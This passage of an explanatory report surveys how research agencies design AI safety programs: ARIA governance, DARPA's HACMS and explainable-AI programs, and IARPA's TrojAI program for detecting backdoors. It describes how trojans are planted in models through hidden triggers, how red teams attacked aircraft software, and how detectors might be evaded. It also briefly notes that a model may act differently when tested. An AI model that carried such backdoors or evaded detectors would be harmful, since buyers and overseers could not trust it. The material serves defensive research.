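After the resignation, McDonald let Clifford stay until November 6 while the department began looking for a successor, but tightened the conditions. Until then, ARIA could not agree to any partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to the department every two weeks. McDonald also asked officials to review how the department handles conflicts of interest. He described the original assessment only in outline and didn't directly answer the question about conflicts too serious for recusal.

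Clifford could not simply have steered a grant to Anthropic, since ARIA's board doesn't get involved in individual programs or projects. But the chair sees confidential plans, and Clifford had helped lead the search for a new chief executive. Recusal is also awkward at an agency where so much research uses AI, because the chair might have to leave the room often. Officials had approved the arrangement in private, and it lasted less than a week once people outside government could examine it. It would be better to list incompatible outside jobs before appointing anyone, and to apply the list to program managers too, because they have a far more direct say in who gets money.

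### The American partners

On September 8, the day after Clifford's announcement, Fisher told the Lords committee that ARIA had played no part in the decision to let him hold both posts, and that its chair must not have a conflict that impedes the agency. *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that the committee also pressed her on ARIA's "activation partners", outside organizations, most of them American, that help turn its research into companies.

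Paul Drayson, a former science minister, argued that these firms could end up as "acquisition partners", passing ARIA's best inventions to foreign investors even though the agency is supposed to benefit Britain's economy. Fisher replied that the partners must set up British operations and invest all the money in Britain. She thought a young company's survival mattered more than where its investors came from, and said that ARIA wasn't solely responsible for keeping companies in the country.

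Her conditions address part of the criticism by controlling where the money goes, but a company built in Britain can still be sold to an American buyer. Foreign ownership may be less of a loss for AI safety. If an American AI company adopted a British method for detecting hidden behavior, people in Britain who use its models would be safer even if the profits went abroad. A manager at an agency with an economic mission should agree with the director early on whether that would count as success.

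### Questions for a candidate

An interview should test how a candidate would use money and authority, which a list of publications doesn't reveal. These questions are a reasonable start:

- What result in the first year would convince you that your thesis is wrong, and what would you do with the remaining money?
- Which three or four routes to the goal would you fund, and which of them do you personally doubt?
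- Who is your most serious critic, and would you give that person a contract?
- Tell us about a project that you stopped. How long did you wait after you first suspected it was failing?
- If the program met every target, which AI risks would be no smaller?
- Which AI companies have you worked for or invested in, and which might you want to join afterward?
- Who could take over if you left after eighteen months?

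Candidates should be specific about how they would respond to evidence that they were wrong. A candidate who can't imagine being wrong will probably keep changing the targets, and one who says only that they would "reassess" hasn't thought about it. It is also a bad sign if all the proposed approaches are tied to the candidate's old laboratory, or if the references all come from one circle of researchers. A candidate who has never stopped a project may still learn to, but the agency should ask former colleagues whether they have ever seen the candidate change their mind.

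Some warning signs are in the agency's own behavior. If an appointment requires a long list of recusals, the new manager may be absent from the decisions the agency hired them to make. If the agency wants a famous name to impress ministers, it may get someone who delegates the site visits and phone calls that took up much of the time of the managers Fuchs studied. And if the director can't say what would make them reject the candidate's program, appointing the candidate in effect approves the program.

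## Turning a safety aim into phases and tests

A new program manager often has an aim too broad to test, such as making AI models trustworthy. Before teams can bid for the work, the manager has to decide what would count as success, who will measure it and what result would end the program. At DARPA, managers begin with the Heilmeier questions.

### The Heilmeier questions answered

DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* lists eight questions that the agency uses to assess every proposed program. ARPA-H (2024), the US health research agency modeled on DARPA, uses them too. Here they are, slightly reworded, with answers for an imagined program on detecting hidden behavior in AI models. All the figures are invented.

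1. *What are you trying to do, in words free of jargon?* Give the buyer of an AI model a way to find out whether someone has planted a harmful behavior in it.
2. *How do people do it today, and what are the limits?* Testers put thousands of questions to the model and read the answers. They miss any behavior whose trigger they never happen to type.
3. *What is new, and why should it succeed?* The detector examines the model's internal activity. The bet is that a planted behavior leaves traces there even while it is dormant.
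4. *Who cares?* Hospitals, banks and government agencies that use models they didn't train. They could reject a tampered model before installing it.
5. *What are the risks?* Each way of planting a behavior may leave a different trace. Detectors may pick up the testers' habits and miss other people's tampering. Publishing a good detector could help attackers evade it.
6. *How much will it cost?* £32 million: £28 million for research teams and £4 million for an independent test and evaluation team.
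7. *How long will it take?* Three years, with a first phase of one year and a second of two.
8. *What are the mid-term and final exams?* After a year, a detector must catch 70% of tampered models that its makers have never seen, with false alarms on at most 5% of clean ones. By the end it must catch 95%, with false alarms on at most 1%, even when the people planting the behaviors are trying to evade it.

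The bet on internal traces is the answer most likely to be wrong, so the first phase should test it. Testing takes an eighth of the total budget, a share similar to what real programs spend. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity proposals, ARIA plans to pay one independent team £2–3 million, out of £20 million, to attack the systems that the other teams build.

### From the answers to a stopping rule

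"Trustworthy" could mean many things, so the manager in this example narrowed it to one decision that the research could change, a buyer's choice of whether to install a model. The program can then measure whether a detector flags tampered models.

The test team must also be able to afford the measurement. To be 95% confident that a detector raises false alarms on fewer than 1% of clean models, testers would have to run it on about 300 clean models without a single false alarm. They can't train 300 large models for £4 million. They could use small models, or make many variants of a few large ones, but then a good score would be weaker evidence about the models that buyers use. If that compromise is unacceptable, the manager should loosen the target before the program starts.

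The work divides into three technical areas. In the first, competing teams build detectors. In the second, another team turns the best methods into a tool that a buyer's own staff can run. In the third, a test and evaluation team plants the behaviors and scores the results, and its contract bars it from building detectors.

The manager should write the stopping rules before launch, while nobody has a result to defend. A team that reaches 70% at the first exam continues, one below 50% stops, and the manager uses judgment for scores in between. *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) describes this sort of flexibility at ARPA-E, where managers can abandon a project or shrink or expand its budget and timeline.

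The program needs a stopping rule of its own. If no detector beats ordinary questioning on kinds of tampering the teams haven't practiced on, the bet on internal traces has probably failed, and the manager should publish the results and return the remaining money. The program should also stop if a product already on sale can pass the final exam.

### HACMS and the helicopter

DARPA's HACMS program applied the same steps to a broad worry about hackers. In 2011 the computer scientists Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage showed that they could replace all the software in a car without touching it. One method was a doctored song that took over the car when played on its CD player. HACMS aimed to build vehicle software that remote attackers couldn't take over, by proving mathematically that the software lacked the flaws they usually exploit.

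*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) explains why this had become plausible. Between 2002 and 2011, software for solving the logic problems behind many proofs had become about 25 times faster on a standard set of problems. There were also already machine-checked proofs for two practical pieces of software, the seL4 kernel and the CompCert compiler, which translates programmers' code into machine instructions.

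At DARPA's *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) Proposers' Day* (2012), Kathleen Fisher, the first program manager, said the work would run in three 18-month phases. She divided it into five technical areas. Experts on military vehicles would choose the vehicles and adapt them. Two groups would develop ways of writing verified software, one for operating systems and the other for control systems. Another group would combine the pieces, and a "red team" of professional hackers would attack the result.

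The performers working on aircraft had to protect a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Every researcher could study the quadcopter's open-source software, but only Boeing's engineers could see the helicopter's. Researchers developed their methods on the quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the helicopter. This arrangement kept Boeing's software secret and tested whether people who hadn't invented the methods could use them.

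DARPA decided in advance that an attack would count as successful if the red team ran its own code on the vehicle, fed it false sensor readings or kept its users from completing their mission. The red team had to attack remotely, but it had the source code and design documents and sat in on design meetings.

The red team first attacked the unmodified quadcopter and helicopter, and succeeded easily. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took control. They compromised the helicopter within an hour, according to *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, who rebuilt the software for both aircraft.

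In the first phase, the researchers rewrote most of the quadcopter's software, much of it in Ivory, a new programming language that rules out common memory errors. They proved that the aircraft would reject any message without valid credentials and eventually act on any valid message that reached it. The red team then had six weeks to break in and failed.

The second phase was more realistic, because few owners can replace all the software in a vehicle. The researchers left an unverified camera program on the aircraft but used seL4 to isolate it in a compartment away from the flight-critical software. DARPA then gave the red team full administrator control of that compartment. During one flight the team destroyed the quadcopter's camera program but couldn't get out of the compartment or disrupt the flight. The helicopter's defenses also held, in flight tests 18 months ahead of schedule. DARPA's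 case study *HACMS* describes an attack on the helicopter in the air, during which the two test pilots aboard noticed no difference in how it flew.

By the final phase, the attacks on the helicopter included an infected maintenance device plugged into its USB port and a camera with malicious software preinstalled. Both attacks had worked on the original software but now failed. In its last report, which Cofer and colleagues quote, the red team found no memory corruption or breach of isolation in any of the verified components it assessed. After the program ended, DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON convention to try to hack the quadcopter, and none succeeded, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*.

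Most public information about HACMS comes from people who ran it or worked on it. But the red team had hacked the original aircraft, so a lack of skill is unlikely to explain the team's later failures. DARPA has since used the tools on satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. Fisher notes in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that Congress also directed the Defense Department to study HACMS's methods.

### What the proofs left uncovered

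An attacker could still jam the radio link. Someone who stole an authorized user's credentials could also order the aircraft to crash, because the designers had chosen to make it obey any command from an authorized user. The program assumed the hardware had no faults.

Much of the software had weaker guarantees than the word "verified" suggests. About 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code were new, but for many of them the researchers had ruled out only certain kinds of error and had not proved that the code did everything it should. The helicopter's flight-control computer kept an unverified commercial operating system because its hardware required one. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because another computer, running seL4, stood between the flight-control computer and the outside world. The tool that assembled the final software was also mostly unverified.

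Even seL4's proof had limits. *seL4*, the original paper by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and a small amount of low-level code were correct. Later work removed the need to assume that the compiler was correct.

Gaps like these can matter. The computer scientist John Regehr tested compilers on randomly generated programs and found 325 bugs, including a few in CompCert. The CompCert bugs were all in parts that the proof didn't cover or in its assumptions about the hardware. He found none in the proven part after about six years of computing time. A red team can therefore help a verification program by attacking the assumptions as well as the code.

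### What a proof costs

ARIA estimates that verifying seL4's 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years. That is about a line and a half of finished code per person per working day. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein and colleagues (2014) report that designing and writing the kernel took only 2.2 person-years, while proving it correct took 20.5, including nine spent on tools and methods that others could reuse. Security proofs took another 4.1, and verifying a speed improvement took 0.4. The first complete proof, in 2009, covered only 7,500 of the lines, according to *Proof Statistics*, a page from Trustworthy Systems, the group that built the kernel.

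Testing and early use had turned up 16 bugs in the main code, and the proof revealed another 144. Klein and colleagues estimated that a team with their tools could write and prove a similar kernel in about eight person-years, not counting the security proofs. But proofs also need upkeep. When the developers redesigned the part of seL4 that decides which task runs next, proving the new version correct took nine person-months.

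The labor that proofs require explains much of how HACMS worked. At seL4's rate, 80,000 lines would have taken more than 230 person-years. The researchers therefore used the most laborious proofs for the few components on which everything else depended, used less laborious methods for most of the rest, and isolated what they couldn't verify. Fisher and colleagues also advise writing code and its proof together, because proving something about existing code is harder.

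The figure of 27 person-years is out of date for budgeting a program now. AI models can write proofs, and DARPA's *Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems* program aims to make proofs easier for ordinary engineers. Gerwin Klein told the seL4 Summit (2025) that, as part of that program, the share of seL4's Arm platforms with a verified version had risen from 13% to 90% in a year.

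### Why HACMS was easy to test

Anyone can see whether an attacker has taken control of a helicopter. The unmodified aircraft gave DARPA a baseline, and DARPA could make the attacks harder in each phase while still testing whether they succeeded. It could also hire professional hackers to play the attackers, because their skills and methods are much the same as those of real ones. The imagined detector program can run this kind of test only for planted behaviors.

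The aircraft's main security rule was just to obey authorized commands and reject all others. A helicopter also doesn't behave differently because it is being tested, as an AI model might. Researchers didn't have to measure what a person was thinking, as they must in a program on explaining AI decisions.

A safety program can still borrow from HACMS. Before the first phase, the test team could run existing detectors on tampered models to see how much the detectors could improve. The manager could define in writing what counts as a successful evasion. In the second phase, the people planting behaviors could have full access to the detectors, as the red team had to the aircraft's code. This would be a much harder test than making attackers guess how the detectors work.

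### Paying for everything at once or in stages

DARPA planned from the start not to eliminate any HACMS teams, because they were building parts of the same aircraft and dropping one could have left a part missing. In the detector program, the teams would offer competing solutions to the same problem, so the manager could start with many and drop most of them.

Suppose the manager has £28 million for research and eight promising teams. She could give each team £3.5 million at the start. For the same total, she could instead give each team £1 million, test the results after a year, and give the best two another £10 million each.

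Suppose also that six of the eight approaches will fail however much money they get, and nobody knows which six. A team using one of the other two has a 20% chance of producing a good detector if it gets £3.5 million, and a 60% chance if it gets £11 million in total.

If every team gets £3.5 million, both workable teams will fail 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). The chance of at least one good detector is therefore 36%.

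The staged plan depends on how accurate the first test is. If the test is 80% accurate, a workable approach passes 80% of the time and an unworkable one fails 80% of the time. The manager picks two teams at random from those that pass, filling any remaining places at random from those that failed. She gets both workable teams about 30% of the time, one of them 58% of the time and neither 12% of the time. Two workable teams have an 84% chance of producing at least one good detector, and one has a 60% chance. The overall chance of a good detector is 0.30 × 84% + 0.58 × 60%, or about 60%.

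| Funding plan | Chance of at least one good detector |
|---|---|
| Eight teams with £3.5m each | 36% |
| Staged, with a perfect first test | 84% |
| Staged, with an 80% accurate first test | 60% |
| Staged, with a first test no better than chance | 29% |

If the test is no better than a coin toss, staging is worse than funding everyone, because the manager is likely to drop the workable teams. With these numbers, the two plans break even at an accuracy of about 58%. A safety program could fall short of even that modest accuracy if its first-year test uses small models with crude triggers, because the test may reward methods that work only under those conditions. Before cutting anyone, the manager can test a few detectors on larger models. If the rankings change completely, she shouldn't base the cut on the first-year results.

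Staging also beats funding everyone only if the larger grants raise a team's chance of success enough. If £11 million gave a workable team only a 30% chance of success, the staged plan would succeed about 33% of the time, slightly less often than funding everyone. This could happen if the teams were short of ideas or of access to good models, since more money might not fix either problem.

A delay can also erase the staged plan's advantage. Suppose the eight-team plan finishes in two years and the staged plan in three. In the extra year, an AI company might release its own detector, or developers might switch to a kind of model that the method doesn't work on. If the chance of either happening is more than 40%, the staged plan's 60% falls below 36%, and the manager should fund all eight teams at the start.

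Shorter stages reduce this risk. In ARIA's cybersecurity call, teams build for six weeks, face a week of attacks, and then spend a week reviewing the results and choosing their next target. This schedule suits software that a small team can finish in weeks, but a method that needs a year to show promise would fail every test until then.

A manager can also let new teams in after a program has started. DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, which tests whether any company can build a useful quantum computer by 2033, started with nearly 20 companies in a six-month first stage (DARPA, 2025). DARPA reopened that stage to newcomers as the field sped up (*Quantum Benchmarking Initiative expands quest to separate hype from reality*, 2026). It judges each company on its own merits, with no set number of winners.

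The detector program could do the same by setting a pass mark, which would let the manager fund three good teams, or one, or none. A rule that the best two teams always advance would commit £20 million even if all eight had failed the first exam.

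## Choosing what to measure: DARPA's explainable AI program

DARPA's explainable AI (XAI) program had a harder measurement problem than HACMS. An explanation succeeds only if a person understands something better afterward, and people often overestimate how well they understand complicated systems.

David Gunning formulated the program in 2015 and was its first manager when it started in May 2017. He had earlier managed the DARPA project that produced Siri. Matt Turek later took over, and the U.S. Department of Defense's *XAI* (2022) names him as the program's lead. The program ended in 2021.

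### The aim and the assumed trade-off

Gunning designed XAI for people who depend on an AI system but didn't build it. DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), gives the example of an intelligence analyst whose software recommends activity to investigate but raises many false alarms. If she knew why the software had picked each item, she could discard more of the false alarms.

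DARPA assumed that more accurate models tend to be harder to explain. A user can follow a decision tree because it reaches its answer through a series of simple questions. But it is often less accurate than a deep neural network, whose calculations mean nothing to most users. DARPA illustrated this trade-off with a chart that placed common methods by accuracy and explainability. It labeled the chart "notional", so the positions were rough judgments, not measurements.

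In its call, DARPA suggested three ways to improve the trade-off. Researchers could change neural networks so that they learn features people recognize. They could build models with a simpler structure from the start. Or they could treat an existing model as a black box, feed it many inputs, and fit a simpler model that imitates its outputs.

One of the funded teams came to doubt that the AI's own accuracy was the right thing to maximize. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus et al., 2021) suggests that a simpler, more predictable and less capable AI may do better when it works with a person, because the person knows when to rely on it. The analyst's employer should care most about how many good leads she and the software find together.

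### How DARPA divided the work

The program had two challenge areas. In data analytics, a system picked out events of interest in video, images and text, and a user decided which of its findings to pursue. In autonomy, a system learned to control a simulated vehicle or play a game, and a user decided when to trust it with a task.

The program had two technical areas. In the first, teams built systems that could explain themselves, and each team needed experts in both machine learning and user interface design. In the second, psychologists studied what makes an explanation work and advised everyone else. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a briefing for applicants, Gunning (2016) expected 8 to 12 system-building teams, each costing $800,000 to $2 million a year. DARPA chose 11, which at those rates would have cost between $35 million and $88 million over four years, not counting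 the psychologists or the tests.

The psychology team came from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition and two partner organizations. The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator. David Aha led its work on XAI and, with Gunning, wrote the fullest account of the program's design.

The first phase lasted 18 months, and each team tested its system on a problem of its own choosing. DARPA planned to compare the teams in the 30-month second phase on common problems set by the evaluator, but it seems to have relaxed this plan. According to Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, the developers and the evaluator would both select the second-phase problems, and the schedule no longer called the tests "comparative". Druce's team, at the company Charles River Analytics, ran its final study on a game it had designed. If each team sets its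 own problem, a manager can learn whether an explanation helped but can't easily tell whose method is best.

The psychologists' task changed too. DARPA had asked them for a computational model that could predict how well an explanation would work, which might have spared later researchers many user studies. Gunning and Aha's schedule required only a theoretical model.

### Two kinds of explanation, step by step

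A saliency map is a picture that highlights the parts of an input that most affected a model's output. One way to make one is to change a small part of the input, run the model again and measure how much the output changes. The larger the change, the brighter that part appears on the map. Repeating this across the input produces something like a heat map.

The Oregon State University team made such maps for an AI agent that played a simple war game. At each turn, the agent had to attack one of four objects. The researchers removed a tank from the agent's input, turned a friend into an enemy, or changed an object's health by 30%, and recorded how much the agent's expected score changed.

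The team also used reward bars, which show what an agent expects to gain and lose from each action. Most game-playing agents learn a single number for each action, the total score they can expect in the long run. Oregon State's agent learned six numbers, one for each type of reward, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one, and added them up:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward expected from taking action a in situation s, and Q_c(s, a) is the part that comes from reward type c. Suppose one attack is expected to earn 120 points for damage to enemies and lose 50 for damage to friends, while another is expected to earn 80 and lose 5. The totals are 70 and 75, so the agent chooses the second attack. A user who saw only the totals would learn that the choice was close. The bars also show that the agent gave up 40 points for damage to enemies to avoid losing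 another 45 for damage to friends.

These bars come directly from the numbers the agent uses to choose. A saliency map shows that changing a tank would change the expected score, but the user has to guess why.

### How the psychologists proposed to score explanations

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) set out the psychology team's measures in *Metrics for Explainable AI*. They hypothesized that a good, satisfying explanation improves the user's mental model, or understanding of how the system works, and that a better mental model leads to better work and more appropriate trust. Each link in this chain needed its own measure.

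*Satisfaction* is how well users feel they understand the system. The team wrote a short questionnaire asking, for example, whether an explanation seemed complete and had enough detail.

A user's *mental model* is what they actually understand about the system. Researchers can test it by asking users to predict what the system will do next, or by comparing users' descriptions of how it works with an expert's. Hoffman and colleagues recommended using more than one such test, because a person can do well on one and badly on another.

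*Task performance* is how well the person does the job with the system's help.

*Appropriate trust* means relying on the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. An explanation that makes an analyst accept every recommendation increases her trust but makes it less appropriate.

DARPA treated a user's ability to find and correct the system's errors as extra credit, since most systems of the time couldn't accept corrections. The evaluator's template compared people who received full explanations from a system, partial explanations or none. It also included an ordinary system that wasn't built to give explanations, to check whether making a system explainable had made it worse at its job.

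Little evidence supported the satisfaction questionnaire. Thirty-five people at a DARPA meeting judged whether nine draft questions were relevant, and the team dropped one that many found confusing. Eight students and junior researchers then used the questionnaire to rate good and deliberately bad explanations of things like cruise control. The good ones averaged about 43 points and the bad ones 30, but the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Hoffman and colleagues still concluded that the questionnaire was valid.

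### What happened when people used the explanations

Oregon State tested its saliency maps and reward bars on 124 people with no training in AI. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) gave one group the maps, another the bars, a third both, and a fourth neither. Participants predicted the agent's choice at 14 points in the game and saw any explanation after each prediction. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions.

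Only the group with both kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than the group with neither. But more explanation didn't reliably help people predict what the agent would do. At three of the 14 points, the group with both did worst and the group with neither did best. Some participants tried to consider everything on the screen, while people without explanations used a simple rule that happened to be right, such as "it attacks the weakest enemy". The group with both also ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

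The study's most useful result for safety came from only eight people, all of whom had seen the reward bars. They noticed that the agent expected large penalties for harming its friends even when it was attacking enemies. This was a real flaw in its estimates, left over from training, when it had sometimes attacked at random. The discovery would barely change an average score for understanding, but a company looking for faults before releasing a system might value it more than a small improvement in everyone's understanding.

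*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018), which DARPA partly funded, tested explanations for systems that answer questions about pictures. In the study, 280 online workers predicted either whether such a system would answer correctly or exactly what it would answer. Some saw heat maps of the parts of the picture the system had used, or bars showing how confident it was. None of these explanations made a statistically significant difference to the accuracy of the workers' predictions.

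After practicing on 50 pictures and seeing the system's real answers, workers predicted its exact answer 51% of the time, up from 21%. They learned its habits, such as answering "no" to "Is it raining?" almost regardless of the picture. Any study of explanations should therefore include a group that gets only practice and feedback. Otherwise the researchers may credit the explanations with what people learned by watching the system.

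Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020), in *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, got a better result with 90 participants and 10,513 trials. Everyone saw the system's answers after each prediction, so the comparison group also got feedback. People who saw explanations were better at predicting whether the system would be right, though the gain was clear only on questions it got wrong, where users most need a warning. But each group had only 15 people, and some explanations contained more than the system's own reasoning, a problem that matters for judging the whole program.

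### The StarCraft study

Charles River's final study came closest to the program's aim, because participants had to decide when to use the AI. They played a small version of the strategy game StarCraft II, defending a base with two groups of five marines. They could hand one group to an AI helper, which the researchers had rigged to fail in about a third of the rounds. One rule made it stop shooting when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines.

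The explanations named the conditions that had led to each action. After studying them, participants understood the helper better and scored higher. They also found ways around its faults, such as luring enemies out of the bottom left corner. Druce and colleagues found no evidence that participants improved significantly without explanations.

Participants needed a lot of support to achieve this success. An earlier, more complicated version of the game had failed because nobody could learn enough about the AI in the hour available. In the final study, an experimenter guided participants through the display and had them read explanations aloud. Even so, some decided after a few failures that the AI was terrible and didn't want to use it. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human would fail in that way. The rigged faults also followed rules simple enough to state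 in a sentence, which may not be true of the faults a system acquires in training.

Earlier in the program, the same team had failed to explain an agent that played Amidar, an arcade game in which the player covers a board while dodging enemies. The agent looked skillful, sometimes turning down a side street just before an enemy reached it, but the team's software couldn't sensibly explain these moves. After much debugging, the researchers began to suspect that the problem was in the agent. They removed enemies, moved the player and marked parts of the board as already visited, and the agent's score collapsed each time. It had memorized good moves for familiar positions and had no general strategy to explain.

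The failed explanation therefore revealed a serious weakness. If DARPA had rewarded stories that satisfied users, the team could have written a false one about a clever agent that dodges its enemies.

### Explanations that sound right but aren't true

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what made the model produce its output. Critics of XAI complain that it measured whether users liked an explanation rather than whether it was faithful.

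The first half of this complaint is unfair, because satisfaction was only one of the program's measures, and the studies by Anderson, Alipour and Druce all tested what people could do or predict. Satisfaction wasn't always misleading either. In Alipour's study, explanations that people rated as more helpful were more likely to lead to correct predictions.

The second half is largely right. Gunning and Aha's list of measures has no separate test of whether an explanation is true to the model. The list includes "accuracy", but users are the ones who rate it, and a user who needs an explanation can't tell whether it is accurate. The original call invited methods that would "'rationalize' plausible explanations of the system's reasoning". It also suggested training a second neural network to write explanations without first identifying the features that the original network used.

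Testing predictions and performance can expose some false explanations, but not all of them. For example, a model might recognize ducks by the water around them, while the explanation mentions the bill and feathers. Users will predict the model's answers well as long as the ducks are on water, but they will wrongly expect it to recognize a duck on a lawn.

Alipour's explanations show how hard it can be to separate the two. The system's heat map selected parts of the picture, and the software displayed labels and descriptions that people had written for those parts. These labels and descriptions may have helped users judge whether a question was hard, without showing how the system had understood the picture.

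Researchers connected to the program, including David Jensen of Charles River's XAI team, did find a way to test faithfulness. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) checked claims that researchers had inferred from saliency maps of game-playing agents. It found 46 such claims in 11 papers, and only three of the claims had any further experimental support.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of this kind by changing the game itself. In Breakout, a player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, and many people believed that agents learn to aim through a gap in the bricks. A saliency map highlighted the area around the gap. But when the researchers moved the gap sideways, the highlighted area didn't reliably move with it, so the map was poor evidence that the agent was aiming there. In Amidar, the maps highlighted the score on the screen. Different changes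 to the displayed score hurt the agent's play by very different amounts, but the maps barely changed. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but can't confirm them.

Tests like these don't need human participants, so a program could run them before paying for user studies. Researchers would change whatever an explanation identifies as important and check that the model's output changes as expected. They would also change things the explanation leaves out, to see whether it missed anything. DARPA's call had included plans for automated tests that developers could run often. Gunning and Aha later argued that an explanation's effectiveness has to be judged by how much it helps people. They were right about effectiveness, but a false explanation can still help people for a while.

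A safety program needs both kinds of test. A faithful explanation is useless if people refuse to believe it, as some of the StarCraft players did. A false but persuasive explanation may be worse than none, because it can lead people to trust a system they would otherwise have checked.

### What the program left behind

XAI's most visible products are its experiments and its methods for running them. The psychology team produced a checklist for judging explanations, the satisfaction questionnaire and a large literature review, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019). DARPA required the system-building teams to deliver software libraries and toolkits. Oregon State also released its game and study materials, and Atrey and colleagues published the code for their experiments.

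The program helped an existing field grow. Researchers had worked on explaining AI decisions since the 1970s, and DARPA's call for proposals cited a 2016 method that could explain the output of almost any model. By the program's second year, major AI conferences were holding workshops on explainable AI. As with most programs, it is hard to say how much of that growth would have happened anyway.

Researchers still use the program's measures. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) used an eight-item Explanation Satisfaction Scale and a separate trust questionnaire. Other researchers have been looking for better measures. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, 2025) describes research in which neither users' opinions nor tests of their mental models predicted how well people and AI would work together, a finding that directly challenges the chain Hoffman's team had proposed.

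Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, including three researchers from the original Oregon State study, warn that the usual ways of scoring people's predictions of an AI's behavior can mislead. In a study of 69 people, they tried an alternative called "Loss in Value" to find out which users the explanations helped.

The program's influence on interpretability research into large language models is harder to establish. Some XAI teams worked on questions that researchers in this field also study. A team led by Raytheon BBN matched individual neurons in a network to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, and Carnegie Mellon's team traced an agent's behavior to the training data that had most influenced it. But both teams built on earlier methods, and the overlap isn't evidence that later researchers got their questions from XAI.

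XAI also had a different purpose from much of the research on large models. It was meant to help analysts and operators in their work, while much of the newer research is for specialists who want to know what happens inside the models. A specialist can test an idea by altering part of a model and seeing what changes, which is closer to Atrey and colleagues' work with Breakout than to a satisfaction questionnaire. XAI's measures become more relevant when specialists must explain a finding to someone else, such as an official deciding whether a model is safe to use.

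## Testing against cases the researchers have not seen: IARPA's TrojAI program

IARPA's TrojAI program paid for software that inspects a finished AI model and estimates the chance that someone has hidden a trojan in it. Unlike XAI's evaluators, TrojAI's testers knew the right answers, because they knew which models contained trojans. They scored the software on models the researchers had never seen, which kept the researchers from memorizing the answers, but some excellent scores still depended on how the testers had built the trojans.

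### A two-year plan that grew

IARPA briefed potential applicants on February 26, 2019, issued its call for proposals on May 2 and accepted proposals until July 25, according to IARPA's *TrojAI*. The research began in 2020. The lead organizations were the chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, the contractor Peraton and the research institute SRI International, and university groups worked under them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, ran the tests with help from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon and Sandia National Laboratories.

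IARPA first planned a two-year effort, according to its *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024). In 2022 it extended the program to cover more kinds of AI and to look for ways to remove trojans as well as detect them. The performers finished in December 2024. The fullest account of the program is its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, January 2026). The report is the program's own account, since Kristopher Reese was the program manager and the performers and testers wrote most of the chapters.

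TrojAI's research teams had to work with a finished model because an agency that downloads a model or buys one from a contractor may never see the training data. Methods that search the training data for tampering were mostly outside the program. IARPA illustrates the threat with software that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their clothing. Someone could train it to treat anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian, and the tampering would not show up in any test where nobody wore the patch.

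The program moved from simple models to complicated ones. NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* dates the first round, on image classifiers, to June 2020. Text models followed in 2021, object detectors and malware detectors in 2022, and game-playing agents in 2023. The first round on large language models came in April 2024, 14 months after Meta released LLaMA, one of the first such models that outside researchers could download and alter.

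### How a test round worked

The testers began by training a set of models, about half of them with trojans. To plant one in a traffic-sign classifier, they pasted a small colored polygon onto pictures of one sign and labeled those pictures as a different sign. The model learned to classify the sign correctly unless the polygon was on it. The testers also pasted polygons onto other signs but kept the correct labels, so that the model had to learn the combination of sign and polygon. They rejected models that performed poorly on ordinary inputs or whose trojans didn't work reliably.

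The testers produced 19,264 models in 27 datasets, plus about 28,000 that they left out. Even a simple image classifier could take five to ten hours to train on a powerful graphics processor.

They then divided each round's models into a training set, a test set and, in most rounds, a holdout set. They published the training set with the answers and kept the others on NIST's computers.

The performers used the training set to build a detector. They sent it to NIST as a sealed container, a single file holding the program and all the software it needed. NIST ran the container on a machine cut off from the internet, and the detector had to estimate the probability that each hidden model contained a trojan. If NIST had sent out the test models, a researcher could have examined the hard ones by hand, but buyers would need a tool that works without its inventor's help.

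NIST posted the scores on a public leaderboard, and teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours. Outsiders could enter too, though IARPA had hoped for more involvement from them. Frequent scoring can let a team overfit its detector to test models it has never seen, by making many small changes and keeping the ones that raise its score. The holdout set was meant to catch this, because an overfitted detector would do worse on models that hadn't been used for those scores.

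The training sets shrank from 1,000 models in the first image round to 12 in the first language-model round. The testers did this partly on purpose, because a detector that needs a thousand labeled examples of a particular kind of model is of little use to a buyer who has only one such model.

### What the scores mean

TrojAI first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, a penalty based on how much probability a detector gave to the wrong answer. A detector that always answered 0.5 got a penalty of 0.69, and a team "beat" an early round by getting below about half of that. One confident mistake could sharply raise the average penalty, so teams spent a lot of time adjusting their detectors' probabilities, and some just kept every answer away from 0 and 1.

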